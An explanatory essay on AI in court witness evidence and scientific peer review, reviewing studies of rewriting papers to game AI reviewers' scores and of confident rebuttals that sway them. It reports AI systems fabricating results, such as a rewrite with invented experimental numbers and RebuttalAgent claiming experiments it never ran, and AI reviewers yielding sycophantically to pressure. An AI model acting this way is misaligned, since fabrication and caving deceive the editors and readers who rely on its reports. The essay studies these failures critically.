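In English civil cases, witnesses usually give their main evidence in a written statement, which a solicitor often drafts. The rules already require the statement to be in the witness's own words if practicable. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, consulted on the use of AI in preparing these statements in *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (February 2026). It proposed that lawyers declare that they had not used AI to generate the content of a trial statement, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the evidence. Lawyers could still use AI for transcription.

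Rephrasing is on that list even though it doesn't always make a statement false. The same witness could say "I think it was him" or "I recognised him", but a judge would give the second more weight. If the witness said "I think it was him", the doubt is part of the evidence.

Some respondents did not agree that new safeguards were necessary. In July, Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI* reported fears that AI could change evidence in ways that are hard to see. The Council's working group was still considering whether existing protections, including cross-examination, might be enough. The eyewitness experiments suggest that cross-examination alone would be a poor safeguard.

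The Civil Justice Council's final report, published in October 2026, recommends that witnesses of fact declare that no AI tool has "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). Expert witnesses could use AI for substance but would have to explain how, in enough detail for the other side to test the evidence. Lawyers would not have to make a general declaration for their own written arguments. Witnesses do not have to make the declaration yet, because these are recommendations to the committee that writes the court rules (Local Government Lawyer, *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*).

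Lawyers already disagree about what "influenced" means. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports concern that even routine preparation and research could count as influence. The declaration also covers only how someone prepared the statement, so a witness could sign it honestly and then spend a week rehearsing for cross-examination with a chatbot. The ban on coaching would still apply, but it could be enforced only if someone found out about the rehearsal.

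### Better writing and better law

Researchers have tested AI more carefully on legal drafting than on rehearsal. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in which law students completed each of six legal tasks with Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources before it answers, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or without AI. Both tools made the students more productive on five of the six tasks, by 38% to 115% with Vincent AI and 34% to 140% with o1-preview.

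Graders scored accuracy separately from clarity, organisation and professionalism. AI improved the students' work fairly consistently on the last three, but much less consistently on accuracy. Students using o1-preview also produced deeper analysis, but their work included some made-up material, such as cases that don't exist. Work done with Vincent AI contained about as little made-up material as work done without AI.

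An earlier trial, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and unevenly. Both trials used models that are now far out of date, and current ones probably make fewer legal errors. The difference between the scores still matters because a supervising lawyer in a hurry may take a clear, well-organised memo as a sign that its author was careful. That sign becomes less reliable if AI improves a memo's organisation more than its legal analysis.

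The students had no opponent, however, and in court somebody is supposed to check the other side's work.

### When both sides prepare

The usual defence of vigorous legal preparation is that the judge or jury hears both sides, so neither has to be impartial. Each side looks for the best evidence and arguments for its own position and attacks the other's. On this view, if AI helps each side make a stronger case, the court should have more evidence and arguments to consider and reach the right result more often.

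Whether AI preparation on both sides helps a judge decide correctly depends on what it adds. Suppose a judge scores each side's case and rules for the higher score. Based on the evidence alone, the side that is right scores 6 and the other scores 4. If both sides use a tool that adds 3 points by polishing their presentation, the score becomes 9 to 7. The right side still leads by 2 points, so the polish has not helped the judge. If the tool instead helps both sides find evidence, and more of that evidence favours the side that is right, the score might become 9 to 5. The argument that preparation helps the judge holds in this second case, because the right side's lead has grown.

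If only the wrong side has the polishing tool, that side wins by 7 to 6. Cheap software might make this imbalance less common. Wealthy clients could always pay for mock trials, and Freshfields argues that AI will help to make the two sides more equal. ZenWitness's founder built it for his own personal injury clients, who may well be facing an insurer with more money. But England's ban on coaching witnesses creates another imbalance, because only witnesses who ignore it go into court rehearsed.

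Equal access may not be enough either, because rehearsal can help mistaken witnesses more than correct ones. If the tool raises the side that is right from 6 points to 7 and the side that is wrong from 4 to 8, the wrong side wins even though both used it.

The defence is weakest when only one side knows the facts. If a company's expert misreads a table, the other side can get the table and show the jury. If a witness describes a private conversation, the opponent may have nothing to compare the account with. Better tools for cross-examination help only when there is a document, a recording or an earlier statement that could contradict the witness. Without one, the cross-examiner has to look for hesitation, vagueness and inconsistency, which witness training is meant to remove.

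No study appears to have measured how rehearsing with AI affects the accuracy of testimony or verdicts. *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (Jones, 2026) reports on a review which found that evaluations of AI in the justice system measure efficiency, not whether AI helps people with their legal problems. Repeating the 1981 experiment with a chatbot in place of the prosecutor would be a cheap way to start.

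## Rewriting a paper for AI reviewers while its evidence stays the same

Unlike an argument in court, a scientific paper has no opponent to attack it, only reviewers. Some of these are now AI reviewers, language models that write a review of a paper and give it a score. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AAAI conference provided AI-written reviews alongside human ones in 2026. At ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference, a detector labelled 21% of the 75,800 reviews as entirely AI-generated. Before submitting, authors can run the same kind of model on a draft as often as they like and learn which objections to expect.

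Yang and colleagues measured how much an author could gain by changing only a paper's presentation. They had a program rewrite more than 500 unpublished preprints, mostly on machine learning. The program could freely reword the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion, as long as it added no scientific claim that the original did not support. It could rephrase the methods and the analysis of the results but had to keep the facts. It could not change the data, tables, figures, equations, proofs or numbers.

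The AI reviewer first wrote three reviews of the original paper, following ICLR's guidelines. The program listed the recurring criticisms and praise, chose from more than 20 kinds of edit, and produced a new version. The AI reviewer then wrote three reviews of that version, and another model compared them with the original reviews. The program kept the new version only if the praise had clearly grown, the criticism had not become much harsher, and the overall result beat the best version so far. Otherwise it returned to the best version and tried different edits. The process ran for up to eight rounds.

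| AI reviewer | Average score before | Average score after | Gain | Papers that gained at least 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | 1.47 | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | 1.24 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | 0.91 | 58.4% |

Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of 10 across the three reviewers, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point. On the reviewers' scale, 3 means reject, 5 is just below the threshold for acceptance and 6 is just above it. The average paper's score rose above the acceptance threshold with GPT-5-mini but ended slightly below it with the two Claude models.

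Random variation can't explain gains of this size. When the same model reviewed the same paper three times, its scores typically differed by 0.1 to 0.3 points. Keeping the best of eight versions favours lucky scores, but this should add only about 0.2 points when scores vary so little. The three models date from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

### What the search adds

Yang and colleagues compared their program with simpler methods on a subset of the papers. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the reviewer, a single rewrite of the whole paper gained 0.33 points, and repeatedly rewriting only the abstract gained 0.46. Eight rounds of standard edits to the whole paper, not chosen to suit the reviews, gained 0.90, and the full program gained 1.53. Most of the gain therefore came from trying many versions and using the reviews to guide the edits.

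Some of the gain also depended on guiding the edits with the same model that gave the final score. In another test, papers gained 1.42 points on average when the two models were the same and 0.88 when they differed. Papers that the program had tuned to GPT-5-mini gained only 0.13 points when Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored them. An author who doesn't know which model a conference uses can still expect to gain something, but less than the main results suggest.

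### Easier to impress than to convince

In 86.1% of rounds, the AI reviewer's new review described greater strengths in the paper than its old one. Its criticisms became milder in 68.4% of rounds and harsher in the other 31.6%. Yang and colleagues conclude that improving an AI reviewer's view of a paper's strengths is easier than resolving its criticisms. Highlighting the paper's merits worked fairly reliably, while attempts to resolve criticisms often made them harsher.

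In 18.4% of rounds, the new reviews contained both more praise and harsher criticism. In 15.8% of the rounds in which the score went up, the criticism also became harsher. An editor who looked only at the score in those rounds would think the paper had improved and would miss the harsher criticism.

Defending a weak point may backfire because it draws attention to the weakness. A paragraph explaining why the authors left out an experiment also reminds the reviewer that the experiment is missing. But the 31.6% covers all rounds, and a round usually combined several edits, so we can't tell how often a direct answer to a criticism made things worse. The figures also rely on a model's reading of the reviews. On pairs of human reviews whose scores were at least three points apart, the model correctly identified the more critical one over 90% of the time, but smaller differences are probably harder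 to judge.

The program kept versions more often when it had changed how the paper described its own importance than when it had polished the prose. It kept 49.3% of versions that repositioned the paper against earlier work and 44.9% of those that expanded the discussion. The rate for versions with local polishing was 27.8%, slightly below the 30.8% for all versions. Because the program chose edits to suit each paper and often combined them, these rates don't isolate the effect of any one edit.

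In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the edits separately. They rewrote each of 120 papers from ICLR 2026 along six dimensions, one at a time and in both directions. For example, one version claimed novelty more assertively and another more cautiously. Five AI reviewers, most of them newer than those in the study by Yang and colleagues, then scored the rewritten papers.

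| What the rewrite changed | Average effect of more | Average effect of less |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on the reported comparisons | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Assertiveness about novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Prominence of the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Technical formality | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Sophistication of the language | +0.02 | +0.01 |

This agrees with the earlier finding that framing matters more than polish, but the effects are much smaller. A favourable rewrite gained only 0.16 points when averaged over the six dimensions. The largest gain for any combination of reviewer and rewriting model was 0.93, and with some reviewers the same kind of rewrite lowered scores. Feedback from a reviewer didn't consistently help more than rewriting the paper a second time. The program in the study by Yang and colleagues discarded versions that scored badly,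 which may largely explain why it did so much better.

The table also shows that describing a paper's novelty more cautiously, or limiting its claims to the settings tested, lowers its score from these AI reviewers by about a third of a point on average. This is a bad incentive, because narrowing a claim to fit the evidence is one of the few changes of wording that can make a paper more correct.

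### From 3 to 6 with no new experiments

Yang and colleagues describe in detail one paper that proposes a measure of how well a method preserves the structure of complex data when compressing it into fewer dimensions. The original version tested the measure on two datasets with five compression methods. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave that version 3 out of 10, a rejection, and listed six weaknesses. It gave the rewritten version 6, a weak acceptance, and raised the scores for soundness, presentation and contribution from 2 to 3 out of 4 each.

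| Criticism of the original | In the review of the rewritten paper |
|---|---|
| Only two datasets | Softened; the review also praised the datasets as complementary |
| No comparison with other measures based on information theory | Softened; the review mentioned the paper's reason for leaving it out |
| Theory not rigorously established | Softened to a lack of deeper theoretical analysis |
| No analysis of computational cost | Gone |
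| Results too similar to those of an existing measure | Gone |
| No clear guidance for users | Gone; the review praised the paper's practical value |

Three criticisms disappeared and three became milder, but the paper had the same two datasets and results. The program added an explanation of why the missing comparison would be impractical. It answered the complaint about theory by restating a known relationship as a formal proposition, without any new mathematics. It presented the similarity to the existing measure as a sign that the two complement each other.

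The AI reviewer also repeated the paper's descriptions of itself. It first wrote that the paper "addresses a genuine gap". After the program made the novelty claim more prominent, the reviewer called the work "the first" to address a "fundamental gap". Whether a paper is the first of its kind depends on what other people have published, which the rewrite had not changed.

Yang and colleagues think the rewrite resolved none of the six criticisms. That seems right for the datasets, the comparison, the theory and the similarity to the existing measure, but it is less clear for computation and guidance for users. The program added an analysis of how much computation is needed to the discussion, and authors can often work that out without running anything. If the analysis was right, it answered the criticism. Better guidance for users may not need new experiments either.

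The second review contained two new criticisms, both about limitations that the program itself had added to the discussion. Yang and colleagues call these limitations decoys because they seem to have drawn the reviewer's attention away from the original weaknesses, though one paper is weak evidence for that. Admitting limitations is good scientific practice, and if these were real, adding them made the paper more candid. But the more serious objections faded at the same time.

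### Where the gains stop

The AI reviewers remained somewhat sensitive to missing evidence. Rewording still raised the score of a paper with a concrete experimental gap, such as using only one dataset or not testing under real conditions, but the score tended to level off at around 5.0 to 5.5. For many papers, this was just below the threshold for acceptance. Most of the improvement came in the first few rounds.

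The ceiling isn't strict, since the paper with two datasets reached 6. It also offers less protection than it seems to. A paper at 5.5 is borderline, and an editor might accept it after a favourable human review or a persuasive reply from the authors, while a paper at 3 would rarely get that far.

### Did only the presentation change?

Yang and colleagues also checked whether their program had preserved the papers' scientific content. Three people compared 30 pairs of original and rewritten papers without knowing which was which. They rated five aspects of each pair from 0 (a material difference) to 2 (no difference). The average scores were 1.93 for the experimental setup, 1.87 for the methods, 1.63 for the core contribution and 1.60 for the results, but only 0.97 for the conclusions and main claims. By the team's threshold, 20 of the 30 pairs had the same scientific content.

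Yang and colleagues take this as support for their design, because the differences were mostly in the framing. But framing can change a paper's main claims, which can be true or false, so the science may have changed even though the experiments didn't. If a rewrite made bolder claims on the same evidence, the paper became less likely to be correct while its score went up. If it toned down exaggerated claims, which was one of the permitted edits, the paper may have deserved a better score. The ratings don't show which happened more often.

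### A single automatic rewrite

Baumann and colleagues had already tried a simpler method. For each of 60 ICLR 2026 papers, they gave a language model the full text and an AI review, and asked for a version that would score higher. They tested every combination of four prompts, two rewriting models and three AI reviewers. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points out of 10, and the method cost about $0.25 per paper. Yang and colleagues got slightly smaller gains when they reproduced it, so the difference between the two studies probably comes mostly from the repeated search.

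However, Baumann and colleagues let the evidence change. Their prompts asked for missing content as well as clearer writing. They inspected five papers that had gained at least a point. Most of the changes were stylistic, but one paper now included an experiment with invented numbers, and another had a new theorem without a proof. The 0.45 therefore combines the effects of better wording and fabrication.

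Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) made a similar criticism in *Review Arcade* and ran a more controlled version of the experiment. Their program made up to ten rounds of edits to 984 computational linguistics papers, guided by AI reviews. The edits worked only in certain scenarios, where they raised the overall score of 36% of the papers. Their AI reviewer was a different model and scored papers from 1 to 5 in half-point steps, so the result isn't directly comparable with the 75.1% in the study by Yang and colleagues. But it suggests that how easily authors can raise their scores depends a lot on the reviewer and the method.

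### Why AI reviewers make the same mistakes

Baumann and colleagues also compared the scores that different reviewers gave the same paper. They used the correlation coefficient r, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when there is no linear relationship. Scores from two AI reviewers were moderately correlated (r = 0.49), but AI and human scores were only weakly correlated (r = 0.15).

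Human reviewers hardly agreed with each other either. The correlation between their scores was 0.14 in the same sample and 0.18 across all of ICLR 2026. An AI score therefore predicted one human's score about as well as another human's score did, so the low agreement between AI and human reviewers is not good evidence that the AI reviewers were poor judges. The sample figures are imprecise because they come from only 60 papers.

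Yang and colleagues report a much closer match, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.61 between AI and human scores. They compared the AI scores with each paper's average human score, which is less noisy than a single reviewer's score. They also used papers from 2024 and 2025 whose reviews were already public, so the models might have seen some of those reviews in training. Yang and colleagues add that the match is weaker in samples with more middling papers, which are the hardest to rank.

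The agreement between AI reviewers may matter more than their disagreement with humans. Averaging the scores of three human reviewers partly cancels out their individual preferences, but averaging doesn't remove a preference for a certain kind of framing that three AI reviewers share. An author who finds wording that one model scores highly can therefore expect some success with the others, as the tests with mismatched reviewers showed. Adding more AI reviewers of the same kind would make the score steadier but not much harder to manipulate.

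### Papers with low scores gain the most

An author may not need to rewrite the whole paper. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only the abstract, which made up about 3.5% of the text in the conference papers they studied. Their main results cover 80 rejected papers, half written by people and half by AI. For each paper, a program tried up to a few dozen new abstracts and kept the one an AI reviewer scored highest. This took about five minutes and cost about $1 per paper.

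The program tried three approaches: rephrasing the abstract without changing its meaning, writing a new one from a summary of the paper, and exaggerating the contribution. For about 38% of papers, at least one approach produced a statistically significant rise in the score. That is well above the 14% or so, at most, that chance alone could produce with three attempts per paper. The average gain in the successful cases was 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. These averages leave out the failures, so they aren't directly comparable with the 1.21 points that Yang and colleagues report for all papers.

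The lowest initial scores were the easiest to inflate. Rewriting succeeded for over 50% of papers that the AI reviewer had first scored below 4, and successful rewrites gained at least 1.25 points on average. For borderline papers, first scored from 4 up to 7, the success rate was below 30% and the gain was about 0.75 points. This would matter most if a conference used AI reviewers to screen out weak papers before anyone read them.

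Published papers were harder to inflate. In a test on 20 *Nature Communications* articles, the success rate was 20% with Gemini 3 Flash and 5% with GPT-5.4 Mini. The 5% is a single article, which could easily be chance. These articles were also about twice as long as the conference papers, so the abstract was a smaller share of the model's input.

Low scores might also rise for a less worrying reason, regression to the mean. A paper that scores badly partly through bad luck will probably do better next time, even if the author has changed nothing important. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation*, tried to rule this out by turning off the randomness in seven AI reviewers, so that the same text always got the same score. They then edited the abstracts of 300 papers from ICLR 2024. For most reviewers, a single standard edit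 lowered scores on average, but scores that had started below the reviewer's average generally rose, while those above it fell.

Turning off the randomness removes chance differences between two reviews of the same text, but a score can still depend on chance details of the wording. A model might give a paper a low score because of one unfortunate phrase, which almost any rewrite would remove. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that scores near the bottom of the scale may rise partly because they have little room to fall. The pattern therefore doesn't prove that AI reviewers are especially easy to mislead about weak papers, but it does show that authors with a low score have good reason to reword and try again.

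Rewriting a paper to raise its score is much less risky when an author can try several versions and keep the best. When Chen and colleagues did this with up to ten versions of an edit, average scores rose. Testing only one version missed more than half of the papers whose scores some version could have raised. A conference that tested its AI reviewer with a single rewrite per paper might therefore wrongly conclude that the reviewer penalises spin.

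If rewording raises the scores of weak papers more than those of strong ones, the gap between them shrinks and a high score becomes less informative. But a low AI score doesn't mean that a paper is wrong, and these studies didn't establish which papers were correct, so they don't show how much rewording raises the false acceptance rate. Researchers can measure that only if they know where the faults are, for example because they planted them.

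### Do clearer papers deserve higher scores?

One objection is that the rewritten papers may simply be better. Clear writing is valuable, and conferences ask reviewers to assess it. It can also reveal a paper's merits. A reviewer who didn't understand why the authors chose their datasets may judge the experiments more fairly after reading an explanation. On this view, some of the original scores were too low, and the rewrite corrected them.

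Baumann and colleagues accept that AI can make papers easier to read, but say their method works without human oversight, adds no real experiments and optimises for what the AI reviewer rates highly. Authors who use it remain responsible for everything in the paper, so they risk committing misconduct without noticing. And if everyone rewrites papers for the same reviewers, scientific writing will become more uniform. The 60 rewritten papers in their study were more similar to each other than the originals were.

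These are good reasons not to let a model rewrite a paper unsupervised, but they mostly don't address the objection. A paper can be clearer and deserve a higher score even if it now resembles other papers. The invented experiment is a better answer because it doesn't make the paper clearer. But Baumann and colleagues don't show how much of the average gain came from changes like that.

Yang and colleagues accept that clarity can justify a more favourable review, but argue that the reviews changed more than clarity could justify. In their example, after the rewrite, the reviewer praised the same two datasets it had previously criticised, and raised its scores for soundness and contribution as well as presentation. They also point out that repositioning a paper worked better than polishing its prose.

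Other results support them. In the study of abstracts by Li, Zhang and colleagues, scores for soundness and contribution rose more than scores for presentation. The new abstracts were also no more fluent, as measured by how predictable the text is to an older language model, though this is weak evidence because predictable text isn't always clear. The experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues is more convincing. Making the language simpler or more sophisticated had almost no effect, but changing the emphasis on evidence and novelty did have an effect. If AI reviewers were mainly rewarding readability, simpler language should have helped more.

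The reply shows that the gains aren't only a reward for better prose, but it doesn't show that they were undeserved. The evidence could justify a new emphasis if the original authors had undersold their results. Yang and colleagues say there is no clean line between clarification and manipulation, because the difference depends on whether the framing matches the science. Finding out would require checking each rewritten paper's framing against its experiments. Neither team did this systematically, and neither had human experts score both versions.

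Even so, the example suggests that the soundness score is unreliable. The experiments were the same and the claims had become bolder, so the evidence should have supported them no better than before, yet the score rose from 2 to 3. Either the first review marked down sound work because of how the paper described it, or the second gave credit for the description. Human reviewers may well make the same mistake, but an author can't ask them for a new score after every edit.

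Yang and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers should score soundness from the methods, experiments and results before they judge the writing. This would stop a persuasive abstract or introduction from affecting the soundness score, provided the reviewer had not read either yet. It might not have helped with their example, because the program had put the new description of the two datasets in the experiments section.

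## Answering reviewers without new evidence

Authors who reword a paper before submitting it have to guess what reviewers will object to. Many conferences also have a rebuttal stage, where authors read the reviews and reply to them. The reviewers can then respond and change their scores before the final decision.

If a reviewer complains that two datasets are too few, the authors might test the method on a third and report the result, or point to a third in the appendix that the reviewer missed. They might promise to add one to the final version. Or they might reply that any expert would recognise two as enough, which gives the reviewer nothing to check.

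The rebuttal stage can decide whether a paper gets in. ICLR accepted just over 30% of submissions in 2024 and 2025. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) found that nearly 20% of the papers in the top 30% before the rebuttal had dropped out of that group afterwards.

### Insisting that an AI reviewer is wrong

In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence alone can change an AI reviewer's score. They took 25 rejected papers from ICLR 2025 and 25 from each of the conference's three grades of accepted paper, 100 in all. Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 reviewed the papers and scored them from 0 to 10. A program then wrote a confident reply that disputed the criticisms but offered no new evidence, and the models scored the papers again.

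Scores rose by an average of 0.42 points with Gemini 2.5 and 0.65 with GPT 5.1, or 0.53 overall. According to the study's text, 81% of papers gained and none lost, although a figure caption gives 89%. Random variation can't explain this, because it would have lowered some scores too.

Rejected papers gained about as much as the best ones, so the ranking would stay much the same if every author argued like this. But authors who argue would overtake authors who don't, and if the conference used a fixed passing score, more weak papers would pass.

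Wang and colleagues tested only this kind of rebuttal, not one with real evidence, so we don't know whether the AI reviewers would have given evidence any extra weight. Half a point for empty confidence would be a fairly small flaw if new results had raised scores by two points. But if new results had also raised them by half a point, we couldn't tell from the second score whether the authors had an answer.

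The study also didn't test a hesitant or neutral rebuttal for comparison. In a separate test, it varied the wording of the papers. Versions with cautious claims scored 0.39 points lower on average, and neutral versions scored about the same as the originals. Bold versions scored slightly lower than the originals, by 0.10 points with Gemini 2.5 and 0.24 with GPT 5.1. Since bold wording didn't help the papers, the rebuttals may have helped for some reason other than their confidence. The models might have raised their scores after any reply, or after a simple request to reconsider.

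The study also did not check whether the original criticisms were right. AI reviewers raise bad objections, and one that drops a bad objection under pressure gives a fairer score, though for a poor reason. The harm is easier to measure on questions with known answers. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Fanous and others, in which models gave way to a challenge in 58% of cases. In about 15% of cases, the models replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

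### Training a model to persuade reviewers

Authors don't have to write these replies themselves. In *Dancing in Chains*, He, Lyu and Fung (2026) train a language model, RebuttalAgent, to write persuasive rebuttals. They base it on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want.

RebuttalAgent answers one criticism at a time, after other software has split the review into criticisms and found the passages of the paper most relevant to each. It profiles the reviewer, estimating whether they lean towards accepting the paper, how sceptical they sound, what worries them most, and how well they seem to know the field. It also classifies the criticism, for instance as a technical error or a missing comparison. It then writes a strategy for this reviewer and this criticism, followed by the reply.

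He and colleagues trained it in two stages. They started with about 70,000 criticisms from real reviews and the authors' replies. For each criticism, larger models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, wrote a profile, a strategy and an improved reply. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, then learned to imitate them. The team left out criticisms that called for new experiments, partly so that the model would not learn to invent results.

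The second stage was reinforcement learning. The model wrote five answers to each criticism, and training made it more likely to produce the ones that scored best. The score had four parts:

| Part of the score | Weight | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct format | 0.1 | A simple program |
| Quality of the profile and strategy | 0.3 | The model from the first stage |
| Quality of the reply: persuasiveness, clarity, use of evidence | 0.3 | The model from the first stage |
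| Variety of style | 0.3 | The model from the first stage |

The model was therefore learning mostly from its own assessments of its replies. He and colleagues added the last part because, without it, the model settled into stock phrases and numbered lists, which they recognised as reward hacking. For this part, they instructed the judge to assess each reply for style and structure, "not for the technical correctness of its content".

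### Scoring replies without checking the facts

To evaluate RebuttalAgent, He and colleagues trained another model to grade replies from 0 to 10 on attitude, clarity, persuasiveness and constructiveness. On 6,000 criticisms, RebuttalAgent averaged 9.42, compared with 7.96 for the untrained Qwen3-8B and 9.21 for OpenAI's much larger o3. Experienced reviewers rated replies to 100 criticisms on the same four qualities and also ranked RebuttalAgent first, giving it 9.57 and o3 9.26. When GPT-5 graded the replies instead, o3 scored 8.64 and RebuttalAgent 7.83.

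Persuasiveness, one of the four qualities, included how well a reply supported its argument with evidence, but neither the graders nor the human raters separately rated whether its statements were true. The evaluation also didn't measure whether any reviewer changed a score.

Constructiveness could even reward false statements. It covered the authors' commitment to revising the paper and the specific actions they had taken, but a grader who sees only the reply and parts of the paper can't tell whether they took those actions. In an example He and colleagues use to showcase RebuttalAgent, a reviewer asked how a method defines a mathematical space and whether the choice affects performance. RebuttalAgent replied that "we have conducted additional experiments", described the results, and referred the reviewer to "Section X.Y". The program cannot run experiments and had only the review and an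 excerpt from the paper to work from.

He and colleagues praise this reply for recognising that the reviewer wanted empirical evidence. An honest author could use it as a list of experiments to run, then report the actual results. The team also tells authors to check the output and not to let it replace their own analysis. But an author in a hurry could send the reply unchanged, and it would probably look better supported than an honest reply that admitted the experiments were missing.

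In another example, a reviewer asked whether an algorithm has to restart when certain variables are added. The version of RebuttalAgent trained without the reward for variety said yes, and the final version said no. He et al. compare the two replies only on style and content richness, and prefer the final version's. They don't discuss which answer is correct.

The researchers also trained a version using their grading model's score as the reward. The grading model scored this version slightly higher than RebuttalAgent, 9.45 against 9.42, but human raters scored it lower, 8.96 against 9.57. The human ratings cover only 100 criticisms, though, and like the grading model's scores, they measure how good a reply seems.

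Other developers have paid more attention to facts. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI tools for research, describes a rebuttal tool called Defend, whose developers report better factual correctness as well as stronger arguments. The survey also notes that rebuttal tools generally can't produce the new experiments that reviewers ask for. Some other research systems can run experiments; ARIS, for example, ran more than 20 overnight and removed claims that the results didn't support.

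### How reviewers responded to real rebuttals

Kargaran and colleagues compared reviewers' scores before real authors replied with the final scores, for more than 73,000 reviews at ICLR 2024 and 2025. Between 75% and 81% of scores stayed the same, 17% to 23% rose, and about 1% fell. The most common change was from 5 to 6, across the acceptance threshold.

GPT-4o classified author replies by strategy for a sample of 4,000 papers. Evidence-backed clarification included new experiments, but also technical details, citations and references to results already in the paper. Vague defence included repeating a claim, making a broad assertion and promising unspecified improvements. GPT-4o's labels matched human labels 81% of the time.

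They then fitted a statistical model to see which features of a review and its rebuttal were associated with a change in score. A positive number in the table means the outcome was more likely, after accounting for the other features.

| Feature | Score rose | Score stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence-backed clarification | +0.23 | −0.20 |
| Vague defence | −0.29 | +0.26 |
| Bare agreement or disagreement | +0.19 | −0.14 |
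| Higher scores from the other reviewers | +0.55 | +0.01 |
| Higher first score from this reviewer | −1.01 | +0.08 |

Replies with evidence went with higher scores and vague replies with unchanged ones, as one would hope. But both links were weaker than the link with the other reviewers' scores, and they varied a good deal when the team refitted the model. The number for bare agreement or disagreement was positive, which looks odd because a reply that only says "we disagree" offers no evidence. But such a reply also counts as a vague defence in the model, so the positive number may only mean that it did less badly than other vague replies.

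### Why higher scores don't show that papers improved

A team with a sound method and enough time can answer reviewers by running the missing experiment and reporting a good result. If the method fails on an additional dataset, the team may prefer to be vague. In that case, stronger papers would get both better rebuttals and higher scores, even if the rebuttals had no effect. Kargaran and colleagues accept that their results are correlations and don't show what caused the scores to change.

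Reviewers also influence each other. Disagreement between reviewers of the same paper shrank by 9% to 10% during the rebuttal stage, and by more than 40% for the papers that ICLR chose for talks. Many scores changed, mostly upwards, within an hour of the reviews' release, when authors had had little time to reply. Those reviewers had probably just seen the other reviews.

Even if a rebuttal did raise a score, the paper might be no better. When authors point out a result that the reviewer overlooked, the new score is fairer, but the paper is the same. GPT-4o also labelled replies by their content, without checking whether it was true. It would probably have labelled a reply like RebuttalAgent's, with its invented experiments, as evidence-backed.

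A reviewer may also raise a score in return for a promise. *What Can Natural Language Processing Do for Peer Review?* (2024) explains that authors usually keep such promises in the final version of the paper, which they prepare after acceptance. By then the reviewer has already given the score. Kong and colleagues cite an audit of ICLR 2025 that found authors made an average of 11.8 commitments per paper during the rebuttal and failed to keep about a quarter of them. Missing experiments were among the most common broken promises.

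Finding out whether rebuttals improve papers would require comparing the versions before and after the rebuttal and checking the changes. Kargaran and colleagues point out that even then it would be hard to tell whether the rebuttal, the original review or something else led to an improvement.

### Do people give way less easily?

| | AI reviewers, confident reply without evidence | Human reviewers, ICLR 2024 | Human reviewers, ICLR 2025 |
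|---|---|---|---|
| Scores that rose | 81% | 17% | 23% |
| Scores that fell | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Average change | +0.53 | +0.28 | +0.37 |

The AI reviewers raised their scores about four times as often as the human reviewers, even though the AI reviewers received no new evidence and some of the humans did. This suggests that AI reviewers are easier to persuade, but the two studies differ in ways that exaggerate the gap.

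One is the scale. The human reviewers could only choose 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, so a reviewer who was slightly persuaded might have left the score unchanged. When human reviewers raised a score, the average increase was about 1.7 points. The AI reviewers' increases averaged about 0.65 points, less than the smallest step a human reviewer could take.

Human reviewers can also ignore a rebuttal, whereas the AI reviewers had to respond. Only 40% of human reviewers joined the discussion in 2024, and 51% in 2025. Based on Kargaran and colleagues' figures, about 35% of those who took part in 2024 raised their scores, and about 40% in 2025. That is still only half the AI reviewers' rate, and the humans who took part may have done so because they were already open to changing their minds.

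## Revising papers with AI feedback: are the gains real?

A program that can edit code and run experiments can do more about a criticism than reword the paper. Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, built one and tried it on 30 papers submitted to ICLR, which had rejected 25 and narrowly accepted the other five.

The program starts with a paper, its code and a set of reviews. It has to address every criticism, whether by reproducing results, adding comparisons with other methods, running new experiments or rewriting the text. It is not allowed to replace the paper's main idea. An AI reviewer then reads the new version without seeing earlier drafts or scores, searches the literature, and writes a review that guides the next round. Five rounds take about nine hours and cost about $65 per paper.

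The AI reviewer gave the original papers an average of 5.37 out of 10, and the best version of each paper an average of 6.53. Only 12 of the 30 originals scored at least 6, but the best version of every paper did.

The feedback seems to have mattered. In separate runs without reviews, the program received only the same general instruction every round to criticise and improve its paper. It could run the same experiments, but its scores rose much less. Starting from an AI review worked about as well as starting from the conference's human reviews.

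### What a real repair looks like

One of the papers was about backdoor attacks on image models, in which an attacker poisons the training data so that the model fails whenever a picture contains a certain trigger. Researchers usually measure the damage by comparing the model's output with and without the trigger. But the trigger in this paper covers 10% of the picture, so it would make any model do worse, poisoned or not.

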